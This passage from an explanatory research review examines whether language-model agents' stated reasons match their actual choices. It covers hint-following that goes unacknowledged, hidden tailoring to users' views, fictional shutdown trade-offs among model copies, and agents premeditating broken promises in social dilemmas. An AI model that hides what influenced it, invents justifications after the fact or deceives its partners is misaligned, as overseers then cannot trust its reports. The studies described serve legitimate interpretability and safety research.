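The reasoning can also look like an independent solution when it isn't one. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint and invented arithmetic to fit. An agent's payoff calculation could be misleading in the same way.

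*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored that answer or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. In 69.7% of those cases, an LLM judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

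These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor hint, the judge found that the reasoning relied on the hint in 53.9% of cases. A second method accepted any matching phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of judges. It found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria broader. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

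A larger gap appeared between the private reasoning and the answer a user would see. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they had little reason to discuss the hint in their answers because the prompt asked them only to select an answer. Whatever the cause, a researcher who reads only an agent's justification could miss an influence that is explicit in its private reasoning.

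In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text leaves things out, so a model might omit a hint in one explanation and mention it in the next. To test this, they sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the probability that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for a small Gemma model, but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside the answer, sampling more explanations made little difference.

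The objection is partly right, because an incomplete reason can still be a true one. But a high score over 16 explanations doesn't mean that any one of them is likely to mention the hint. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 will do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but someone who reads a single explanation will miss the hint 87% of the time. Repeated sampling is more useful for separating influences an agent sometimes mentions from those it never mentions.

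### Influences that arrive through a tool

Agents also get information from outside the message that asks them to choose. An agent might look up a partner's record with a tool, or have to infer a partner's intentions from raw logs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of an influence affects how often models acknowledge it.

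One of their scenarios concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers added a sign of the user's political views to the user's message or to a tool's output. The sign was either a plain summary or raw material such as e-mails or browsing history. Among answers that matched the user's views, they counted how often the private reasoning contained a stated decision to tailor the answer. A mention of the user's views alone did not count.

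All 15 models stated a decision to tailor to the views less often when the views came through a tool than when they came in the user's message. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All the models also stated it less often when they had to infer the views from raw material. Every model tailored without saying so more often with tools than with the user's message. Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help, since it narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they began to leave out more of what came from the user's message.

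Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. Each scenario had versions with opposite views, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match half the time. Overall, 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they did not show that the cue changed each answer. If views from a tool influenced fewer answers, models would also have had less influence to report.

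Game experiments should test an influence in the form agents encounter during play. An agent might openly discuss a partner's record when the prompt includes it, but not after retrieving the same record with a tool.

### Changing one fact at a time

Agents in games mostly respond to facts that are part of the decision, rather than to artificial influences such as hints. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) studied such facts with a single agent, which had to decide whether to launch a system immediately or first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and a cancellation earned nothing. The prompt also gave the penalty for inspecting, the probability that inspection would reveal a problem, and how serious the problem might be.

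The models behaved differently but gave similar reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96% of runs and o3 in 48%. An LLM judge classified at least 92% of each model's reasons as weighing expected costs and benefits, whether the model inspected or not. That label was too broad to explain the difference in inspection rates, especially since the judge had to apply it to any reason that compared costs and benefits, and every prompt supplied the numbers to compare.

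Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one fact and asked again. When the cost was removed, the models inspected in 91% to 100% of these cases and almost always mentioned the change. Replacing scattered background records with a named report that the model could look for changed 48% to 80% of decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the report.

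Explanations also sometimes named a factor that had not changed the decision. When the probability of a problem rose to 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The students who blamed the noise of a power saw for ratings that the noise had not affected made a similar error.

But an agent can consider a fact honestly and find that it makes no difference. Suppose an undiscovered problem always makes the launch fail, and inspecting lets the agent cancel in time. With probability *p* of a problem and inspection cost *k*, inspecting gains:

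150 × *p* − *k*

At the highest numerical cost, 60 points, inspecting is worthwhile when the probability is above 40%, so an agent making this calculation should always inspect at 70%. But if the problem is only a mislabeled setting that affects no users, the agent can reasonably skip the inspection at any probability. Some of Sonnet's explanations may therefore have been accurate. To find out, a researcher would have to examine separately the cases where the problem was serious enough to matter.

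*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a loan applicant's religion, which should be irrelevant, affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model judged 2,500 applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion, and approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, its explanation for rejecting one version cited the applicant's debt relative to income, while its explanation for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all the pairs with opposite decisions, only 12.4% of explanations did.

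That last figure probably overstates the omission. By the standard formula for the test that Arcuschin and colleagues used, their result implies roughly 350 pairs with opposite decisions, about 220 favoring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. If religion pushed every decision in the same direction, those 130 came from chance or incidental changes in wording, which probably produced about as many pairs on the other side. That leaves about 90 pairs in which religion made the difference, so a model that always reported what changed its decision would have cited religion in only about a quarter of the 350. Claude cited it much less often than that, but the experiment can't identify which explanations wrongly left it out.

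### An agent that pays for its own upkeep

Cooperation poses a further problem because different motives can lead to the same choice. An agent may help another because it cares what happens to that agent or because it expects something in return. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, designed choices in which these motives lead to different behavior, so they could infer an agent's motive from its choices and check whether the agent stated the same motive in its text.

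This approach relies on revealed preferences, which are inferred from an agent's choices across varied options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. Most earlier studies had only asked models what they would prefer, so the answers had no consequences for the models.

Perrault and Wilder's prompt tells the agent that it is one of many model instances on a platform, each with its own balance of credits. Every round costs each instance 10 credits for upkeep, and the platform permanently shuts down any instance whose balance falls below zero. A credit is worth about a dollar, and instances may later spend credits on whatever goals they prefer. The agent chooses between two packages of work, which determine what it and another instance will do and earn that round. The researchers used four kinds of choice:

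| What is at stake | Starting balances (agent, other) | Package that favors the agent | Package that favors the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | 100, 100 | a varying amount for the agent | 40 credits for the other |
| The agent's survival | 9, 20 | 1 credit for the agent | 10,000 credits for the other |
| The other's survival | 20, 9 | 100 credits for the agent | 1 credit for the other |
| Pleasant work | 20, 20 | the agent does only tasks it prefers | the agent gives up some of them so that the other gets more |

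An agent with 9 credits that earns 1 has zero left after upkeep and survives. If it earns nothing, it ends at −1 and the platform shuts it down.

In the choice about credits, the researchers varied the agent's own payment until the agent was equally likely to choose either package. An agent that reaches this point at 40 credits values the other's credits as much as its own, while one that reaches it at 10 values them a quarter as much.

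For the choice about work, the researchers first found out which tasks each model tended to pick. For example, GPT Sol 5.6 preferred routine data labeling to tutoring, while Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a mixture. Both packages paid each instance 10 credits, so only the work differed.

The prompt described the other instance in one of seven ways. It could be the agent's own "continuation" or "fork", both with the same model weights and the same text in memory. It could also be another copy of the model with a different history, or a different model. Some of the different models had similar goals or capabilities, and one had mostly used its spare resources to play video games.

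Each choice also had one of three settings. In the baseline, the other instance would not learn the agent's choice. In the public setting, future partners could see the agent's choices. In the repeated-evaluation setting, the prompt described a simulated evaluation that would run many times, in which each model's reward was the average number of credits it accumulated.

### Separating concern from expected return

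Making choices public changes what an agent can gain by helping, while the recipient stays the same. If the agent gives more in public, it is probably giving to earn a good reputation and better treatment later. If it gives just as much in private, that motive is a less likely explanation.

The descriptions of a continuation and a fork differ only in that label, so neither instance is better placed to return a favor. If an agent treats them differently, it is therefore responding to something other than expected return. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern for instances that seem closer to the agent. If the agent treats them alike, the comparison doesn't show whether it cares about both equally or about neither.

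An agent that gives credits to an instance with similar goals could be making an investment, since that instance might spend them on something the agent also wants. Giving the instance more pleasant work is harder to explain as an investment, because the work can't be saved or spent.

The descriptions of goals are less conclusive. An agent that refuses credits to a video-game player may think the credits would be wasted, or may care less about that player. But if it gives as much to the player as to an instance with similar goals, it probably isn't treating the gift as an investment.

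All these inferences depend on assumptions about how agents understand the prompt. For example, the prompt for the choice about work doesn't say which tasks the other instance likes. An agent might assume that a copy shares its tastes but not know what a different model prefers. It would then give up fewer tasks for the different model even if it cared about both equally.

### Three models with different motives

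In the baseline, GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for its continuation, a fork or an instance with similar goals as much as credits for itself, and valued credits for other instances less. It often accepted shutdown so that its continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for any other recipient, including a fork.

Expected return can't easily explain why Sol would give up its existence for a continuation but not for a fork. Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to Sol's concern for an instance it regards as close. But Sol may have regarded the continuation as itself, in which case it gave up nothing it valued. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that the line between self and other is unclear for agents that can be copied. On either reading, a single label changed the choice, so a complete explanation would have to mention that label.

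When choices were public, Sol valued other instances' credits more and gave up more of its preferred work. It did not become more willing to accept its own shutdown or to prevent the other instance's. Sol therefore seems to cooperate both out of concern for instances close to it and out of interest in its reputation.

GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture. It put some value on preventing the other instance's shutdown, however the prompt described that instance, and did so at similar rates in private and in public. But when its choices were public, it gave less closely related instances more credits and preferred work than in private.

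Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with almost everyone. It valued others' credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown for their benefit and nearly always gave up preferred work. Publicity made little difference, which suggests that expecting something in return played only a small part. The main exception was the video-game player, which Fable was more willing to let the platform shut down. The estimate of Fable's willingness to shut down in favor of its continuation in the public setting is very uncertain, because it refused to answer 43 of the 48 requests.

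The agents behaved differently in the repeated-evaluation setting, where an agent that expects copies of itself to decide as it does could earn more, on average, by cooperating with them. Fable valued credits for its continuation or a fork more than credits for other instances, which is consistent with that reasoning. Sol and GLM became much less cooperative overall, and Perrault and Wilder conclude that these two agents' earlier cooperation with copies did not depend on being able to predict them.

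A simpler explanation is that Sol and GLM followed the prompt, which said that each model's reward was its own credits. Their response doesn't show that they can't reason about copies. When Kundu and colleagues gave models an explicit similarity score, most reasoned that way.

### How much of the change appears in the text

Perrault and Wilder next checked whether the agents' texts mentioned the motives these comparisons suggested. They compared the public setting with the baseline and looked for reputation or reciprocity as a reason to cooperate. They also compared the video-game player with an unspecified different model and looked for disapproval of how the player used its resources.

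The texts included the reason each agent gave with its choice. They also included the full private reasoning of GLM, an open-weight model, but only the providers' summaries of Sol's and Fable's reasoning. An LLM judge, GPT Sol 5.6, which was also one of the models tested, decided whether each response stated the relevant motive. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the judge on 90% of them.

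They then divided each change in behavior between the responses that gave the motive and those that didn't. Each group's contribution is:

contribution = share of responses × (group's cooperation rate − rate in the comparison condition)

In an invented example, cooperation rises from 40% in the baseline to 70% when choices are public. Half the responses in the public condition mention reputation, and 90% of those cooperate. Of the other half, 50% cooperate.

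| Responses in the public setting | Share | Cooperation rate | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention reputation | 50% | 90% | 0.5 × (90 − 40) = 25 points |
| Don't mention it | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 5 points |

Responses that mention reputation account for 25 points of the 30-point increase, or about 83%. In the experiment itself, the researchers made this comparison separately for each description of the other instance and each offer, so that a different mix of choices could not produce the change.

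The share can also exceed 100%. If the agent cooperated in only 30% of the responses that don't mention reputation, those responses would contribute −5 points. The total increase would then be 20 points, and the other group's 25 points would be 125% of it. The share becomes unstable when the total change is small. Publicity barely affected Fable's choices, for example, so there was little change for its text to account for.

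GLM's full reasoning named the factor behind most of the changes in its behavior. When it cooperated more in public, most of the increase came from responses that explicitly gave reputation or reciprocity as a reason. But there were important exceptions. For example, GLM treated the video-game player noticeably differently when deciding whether to give up preferred work, and its reasoning did not clearly connect this to the player's habits.

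The closed models' texts captured less. Several changes in Sol's behavior were almost absent from its texts or much smaller there than in its choices. Fable's texts were more informative in most settings but also missed some changes.

This does not show that GLM reasons more openly than Sol, because Sol's full reasoning may have contained motives that its summary left out. The judge also read the reason Sol wrote with its choice, but that reason may also be incomplete. The reply format put it after the choice, so it is an after-the-fact justification.

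To measure how much summaries lose, a researcher could have another model summarize GLM's reasoning, then repeat the calculation on the summaries. If GLM's motives were missing from the summaries too, the difference between the models might come mainly from the kind of text available.

### What a stated motive can still hide

Even when most of a change in choices occurs in responses that state the matching motive, that motive may not have caused the change. Agents that would have cooperated anyway might add reputation as an extra reason once the prompt mentions that choices are public.

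The invented example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose 40 of 100 responses would be cooperative with or without publicity, and publicity turns another 30 from defection to cooperation. All 40 mention reputation, but only 5 of the 30 that publicity changed do. If 5 defectors also mention it, 50 responses mention reputation, and 45 of those are cooperative. The 50 that don't mention it include the remaining 25 cooperative responses.

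These are the same rates as in the table, 90% and 50%. The calculation would again assign 25 of the 30 points to responses that mention reputation, but the agent would not mention reputation in 25 of the 30 choices that publicity changed. The same rates could also occur if the agent mentioned it in all 30. The calculation can't distinguish these cases because it compares group averages, and no single response shows what the agent would have done in the other setting.

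Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by using offers that agents almost never accept in the baseline. If cooperation rose from 0% to 30%, publicity would account for all the cooperative choices, and researchers could count how many of those responses mentioned reputation. They still couldn't tell from the text alone whether the thought of reputation led to the choice.

The decomposition also covers only two comparisons, and neither tests whether Sol's text explains why it would shut down for a continuation but not for a fork. That test would be demanding because the prompt gives the agent no obvious reason to treat them differently, while the public setting practically supplies one.

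Choices are limited evidence too. The credits and shutdowns were fictional, and Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter what current models do. An agent might act generously in this environment because it thinks an evaluator wants it to, but behave differently when real resources are at stake.

The agents' texts don't reliably show whether an agent took being in a test into account when it chose to cooperate. GLM referred to a test or simulation in 19% of baseline responses and Fable in 4%. In the repeated-evaluation setting, which the prompt explicitly described as a simulated evaluation, the rates rose only to 46% and 29%. Sol referred to a test or simulation in 4 of 400 responses across all settings. An agent may have considered that it was being tested without writing about it.

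## Whether the choice follows from the beliefs and rules an agent states

If an agent states both its beliefs and its decision rule, a researcher can work out what it should do. Suppose an agent in the four-player public goods game writes, "I expect two of the others to contribute, and I contribute whenever at least two do." These statements imply that it will contribute. If it keeps its tokens instead, the stated rule did not determine its choice.

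This consistency test works only if the rule is precise enough to apply. "I want a fair outcome" is too vague because it fits almost any contribution. The test also differs from checking promises, because an agent may break a promise to deceive another player but has less obvious reason to misstate a rule that only the researcher reads.

### A poker hand that broke the stated rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, ran this test on models playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. On each turn, a player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). Two numbers help with this decision. Equity is roughly the probability that the hand will win the pot. Pot odds are the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call:

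pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

For example, if the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10 / 60, or 0.167. A player who calls wins the 50 chips with a probability equal to the equity and otherwise loses 10. Ignoring later bets, the average gain is:

50 × equity − 10 × (1 − equity)

Calling has a positive expected value, and so beats folding, when equity exceeds the pot odds of 0.167. With an equity of 0.42, calling gains 15.2 chips on average.

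In one version of the experiment, the prompt gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a rule to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The prompt also required Haiku to write down its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision before acting. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, then restated the rule. The rule implied a raise because the equity was above 0.217, but Haiku decided to call, writing that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

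The rule did not determine whether Haiku should call or raise. It may still have excluded folding, since Haiku also wrote that the call was profitable. The remark about marginal strength could state the real reason for the call, in which case the full text was more informative than the rule alone.

The call wasn't necessarily bad poker either, because comparing equity with pot odds only shows whether calling beats folding. Whether raising beats calling also depends on how the opponents would respond. Haiku may have copied the rule because the prompt required it, without adopting it. If Haiku had broken a rule it came up with itself, that would be stronger evidence that its stated reasons were false.

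### Mismatches that came from the parser

Wang distinguishes two steps that can fail, one from the reasoning to a conclusion and the other from that conclusion to the action. In Haiku's hand, the first step failed because the announced call did not follow from the rule. The second would have failed if Haiku had announced a call and then folded.

To measure failures at the second step, a program has to find the conclusion in the text. Wang first used a parser that searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. If an agent wrote, "I should raise, although against a tighter player it would be best to call," the parser would record a call, and the agent's raise would look like a contradiction. Wang also had agents state their decision on a separate line in a fixed format, which a program can read reliably.

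| Model | Mismatch, free text | Texts the parser could read | Mismatch, fixed line | Replies with a readable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

Almost all the apparent contradictions disappeared. Gemini's two figures seem to come from the same set of decisions, judging by the sample sizes implied by their confidence intervals, so the parser explains the drop. Haiku's lower figure seems to come from the version with the four written lines, so the prompt change may have contributed to its drop.

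The same error could easily occur in a social dilemma. An agent might write, "If the others were contributing, I would contribute 20," and then contribute nothing. A parser that ignored the condition would wrongly record that the agent had not done what it intended.

However, the low mismatch rates are weak evidence that the reasoning mattered. The decision line comes just before the action in the same reply, so the model only has to repeat the decision it just wrote. An agent could ignore all its reasoning, announce a call and then call, and the two would still match.

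### From the stated numbers to the decision

Failures at the first step were more common. Haiku played 150 hands in the version with the four written lines and gave 1,928 complete answers. Wang compared each decision with a reference action, which came from applying nearly the same rule to an equity that software had estimated by simulating the hand 500 times. Haiku matched the reference 62.1% of the time. Wang then sorted the errors with four readable lines by cause, and did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner:

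| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors sorted | 653 | 466 |
| Stated equity was far off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Borderline decision | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Broken rules as a share of all complete answers | 11.3% | 3.1% |

About a third of Haiku's errors came from misapplying the rule it had just written down. Wang notes that this check compares the agent's text with itself, so it doesn't matter whether the reference action is good poker. That is true of any single hand, but Wang counted broken rules only among decisions that differed from the reference and stated a reasonable equity. The share of all decisions that broke the stated rule could therefore be higher than 11.3%.

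In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the rule implied a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. Wang argues that errors in comparing the numbers would have gone in both directions. But raising is the boldest action, so if the rule implied a raise in most hands, even random mistakes would mostly look cautious. Haiku's stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, and the size of that gap is better evidence against such errors.

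Wang suspected that remarks such as "marginal strength" were leading Haiku to override the rule. A new prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about the hand, and raise whenever the numbers justified it. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

This supports Wang's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the prompt both banned the caveats and insisted on the raise. Haiku might have raised more often because the order was firmer. A researcher could separate the two effects by banning caveats in one condition and insisting on the raise in another. If caveats cause the caution, banning them alone should reduce it.

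### Acting on a belief about the other player

In a game of cooperation, the most important belief is usually about what the other player will do. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether models act on such beliefs. The paper calls a choice consistent if it is a best response to the stated belief, meaning that no other choice would earn more if the belief were true.

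In one game, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the opponent's earns 24 extra points, and one whose number is exactly 1 below earns 8 extra. An agent that expects its opponent to pick 60 should pick 58, which earns 82 points. Picking 59 would earn 67, and picking 70 would earn 70.

Zhang and Sarkar told four models how many steps ahead their opponent was thinking. An opponent that ignores the bonuses picks 70, one that anticipates this picks 68, and so on. An LLM judge then read each model's reasoning, without seeing its choice, and identified the number the model expected its opponent to pick. Nearly all the choices fit the stated expectations.

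Consistent choices weren't always correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer in 49% of these games but was within one step of it in 99%. It usually stopped reasoning one step too early, then chose correctly for the opponent it had described. The true rate of consistency may be somewhat lower than reported. The comparison leaves out texts whose beliefs or choices did not match a single depth of reasoning, and confused reasoning is more likely to be excluded this way.

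The models seemed less consistent when they had to infer the opponent's strategy from 30 past moves. Against the opponent that thought furthest ahead, they correctly identified 52 as its usual number in this game. The best response to 52 is 50, but the models picked 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

Picking 70 was the better choice, because the formula that generated the opponent's moves gave 52 a probability of only about 76%. Picking 50 therefore earns about 68 points on average (50 + 0.76 × 24), while picking 70 always earns 70. A test that reduces an agent's belief to one number can make a sensible choice look inconsistent.

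Smaller models did much worse in *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026). Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games with hidden information, including simplified poker. Their actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. In some games a model took the same action whatever the situation.

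Kingston and colleagues asked for the belief in a separate call that did not show the model its chosen action, so the model could not invent a belief to fit it. But when the action and the stated belief don't match, the agent may have ignored that belief or acted on a different one it didn't state. Zhang and Sarkar's models were more consistent, perhaps partly because they wrote their beliefs while working toward a choice and partly because they were more capable.

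The number of options matters too. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three, GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by acting on its stated beliefs. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, part of the problem was a preference for whichever action was labeled "A", even when the researchers changed the order of the options. An agent with this preference could describe its opponent accurately and still choose an action because of its label.

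### Why a social dilemma has no reference answer

Poker players want chips, and a simulator with access to the cards can estimate which action is likely to win chips. Even in poker, Wang's rule is only a rough guide, because optimal play with several players is too hard to compute exactly. In a social dilemma, the payoffs alone don't determine the right choice, because agents can differ in how much they care about the other players.

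*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of preferences that makes this precise. One part of it describes a player who dislikes ending up ahead of the other:

value = own points − β × (own points − other player's points)

The number β measures how strong this dislike is. Suppose the first player in a prisoner's dilemma has already cooperated. If the second player cooperates, both get 65 points. If the second player defects, they get 90 and the first player gets 10. To the second player, cooperating is worth 65 and defecting is worth 90 − 80β, so they should cooperate if β is above about 0.31 and defect if it is below.

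Lu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's β at 0.61 from its choices. They cite a value of 0.24 for people, from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024). The full model includes other motives, but in this simplified version a player with a β of 0.24 defects and one with a β of 0.61 cooperates, even though the two players agree on all the facts and neither has made a mistake.

A researcher therefore has to compare the choice with something the agent has stated, such as a rule (as in the public goods example) or a forecast. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) has agents predict their own actions in a repeated trust game, where one player decides how much money to entrust to another, and then compares the predictions with what they do. An agent contradicts its own forecast if it predicts that it will stop trusting a partner who keeps the money but goes on trusting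 that partner.

### What GPT-4o expected of others

Lu and colleagues also compared how GPT-4o played with how it expected other players to play. They used the August 2024 version, which is now several generations old, and gave it the same games 112 people had played in Van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. The table shows the results for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds.

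| Situation | GPT-4o cooperated | GPT-4o expected others to | People cooperated | People expected others to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 97% | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| After the other cooperated | 98% | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| After the other defected | 2% | 33% | 6% | 11% |

People expected others to behave roughly as they did themselves, but GPT-4o did not expect others to behave as it did. Lu and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency between belief and action. The difference alone doesn't prove inconsistency, because an agent can be more generous than it expects others to be without contradicting itself. It is more relevant whether the agent's choices follow from its expectations and its aim.

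The reported averages allow a rough check. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 45 points each and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. GPT-4o expected 63% of others to cooperate if it cooperated first, and 32% to cooperate if it defected. By its own estimates, its average payoffs as first mover were:

cooperate: 0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10 = 32

defect: 0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15 = 39

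An agent interested only in its own points should have defected, but GPT-4o cooperated in 94% of these games. In a version with different payoffs, the same calculation gives 57 points for cooperating and 47 for defecting, and GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of games. Its choices barely changed, although its expectations would have led a self-interested player to switch from defecting to cooperating.

Lu and colleagues limited replies to 20 characters, so the agents gave no reasons, and the researcher has to supply any rule. If GPT-4o had explained its cooperation in the first version by writing "this maximizes my expected points", its own expectations would have contradicted that explanation, but they would have been consistent with "I want us both to do well".

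Not all language models show this mismatch. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, which almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and tended to expect little cooperation from others.

### Testing beliefs without knowing the aim

Researchers can test an agent's stated beliefs without assuming what it wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model some facts about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested all 16 combinations of four model configurations and four sets of cases.

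The stated probabilities had to meet two requirements. First, a stated probability should include all the information about whether the patient is ill that the model's decision reflects. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 have the condition, compared with 20 of the other 100, the decisions reflected information that the stated 30% left out.

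Second, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should become more likely to choose actions that make more sense when the patient is ill. It doesn't need a fixed threshold and can choose partly at random.

All 16 combinations failed the first requirement, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly met the second requirement, six were borderline, and one, Llama on cases of fever in children, clearly failed.

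A model can fail the first requirement even if it stated its probability accurately, because the test assumes that it weighs the harm of a wrong diagnosis in the same way for every patient. If it diagnoses older patients more readily because missing an illness would harm them more, its decisions can still reveal something about their health.

The method could also work in a social dilemma. A researcher could show an agent the records of many partners, ask in one conversation how likely each partner is to cooperate, and ask for the agent's move in a separate conversation. Both players would have to move at the same time, so that the agent's move could not influence the partner's. If the agent's moves predicted the partners' behavior better than its stated probabilities did, those probabilities would be incomplete. But an agent that is kinder to copies of itself might also fail this test, just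 because it cares more about some partners than others.

### Texts that fit the choice without causing it

An agent may state a rule and a belief only to justify a decision it has already made, so a text can pass every consistency test and still be unfaithful. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing a pass on their tests as closer to "failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving that the model holds the belief.

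An agent's prompt can also produce both its written justification and its choice. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents prompted with fair, greedy or selfless beliefs played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Fair agents opened with a fair proposal in 848 of 900 games, greedy agents with a greedy one in 896 of 899, and selfless agents with a generous one in 740 of 899. If a fair agent had also written "I believe in equal treatment", the sentence would have matched its proposal, but the prompt could have led to that proposal even if the agent hadn't written the sentence.

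Researchers can check whether an agent fitted a stated belief to its choice by asking for the belief in a separate conversation, before the agent chooses. If the agent puts the chance that others will contribute at 60% when asked separately, but at 5% when explaining why it kept its tokens, the second figure is probably an excuse. If the figures match, the agent didn't make up the belief to fit the choice, but something else may still have driven the choice.

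## Private plans and public promises compared with actions

Researchers can ask an agent for a private plan, let it make a public promise, and compare both with what it does. Because the agent writes the plan before it acts, the plan can't be an excuse made up afterwards. Two studies by largely the same researchers seem to conflict on whether agents break promises deliberately. In one, agents that broke a promise had usually planned to. In the other, more than half of the texts that accompanied broken promises contained no acknowledgement that a promise was being broken.

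### Planning to break a promise

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. In every round, each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do, announced an action to the group, and then privately chose its action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

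One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of that, 1.2, for a dish worth 5 more, and so gains 3.8 whatever the others order. Yet each diner ends up with a net 3 if all five order the cheap dish and only 2 if they all order the expensive one.

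An agent breaks its promise if its action differs from its announcement. The study calls a broken promise premeditated if the agent had planned the action it took. For example, an agent might plan to order the expensive dish, announce the cheap one, and then order the expensive one. If it planned and announced the cheap dish but then ordered the expensive one, the broken promise was impulsive.

The table shows how often agents broke their promises in three of the games, with the share of those broken promises that were premeditated in brackets. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent that volunteers gets 0. The others get 1 each if somebody volunteers, but everyone loses 5 if nobody does.

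| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| Public goods game | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |

Across all six games and three models, agents broke about 49% of their promises, and about 79% of the broken promises were premeditated. The abstract of *When Agents Lie* also gives a premeditation rate above 96% for GPT-5.2 in a game about a crowded bar, but the full results report 32%.

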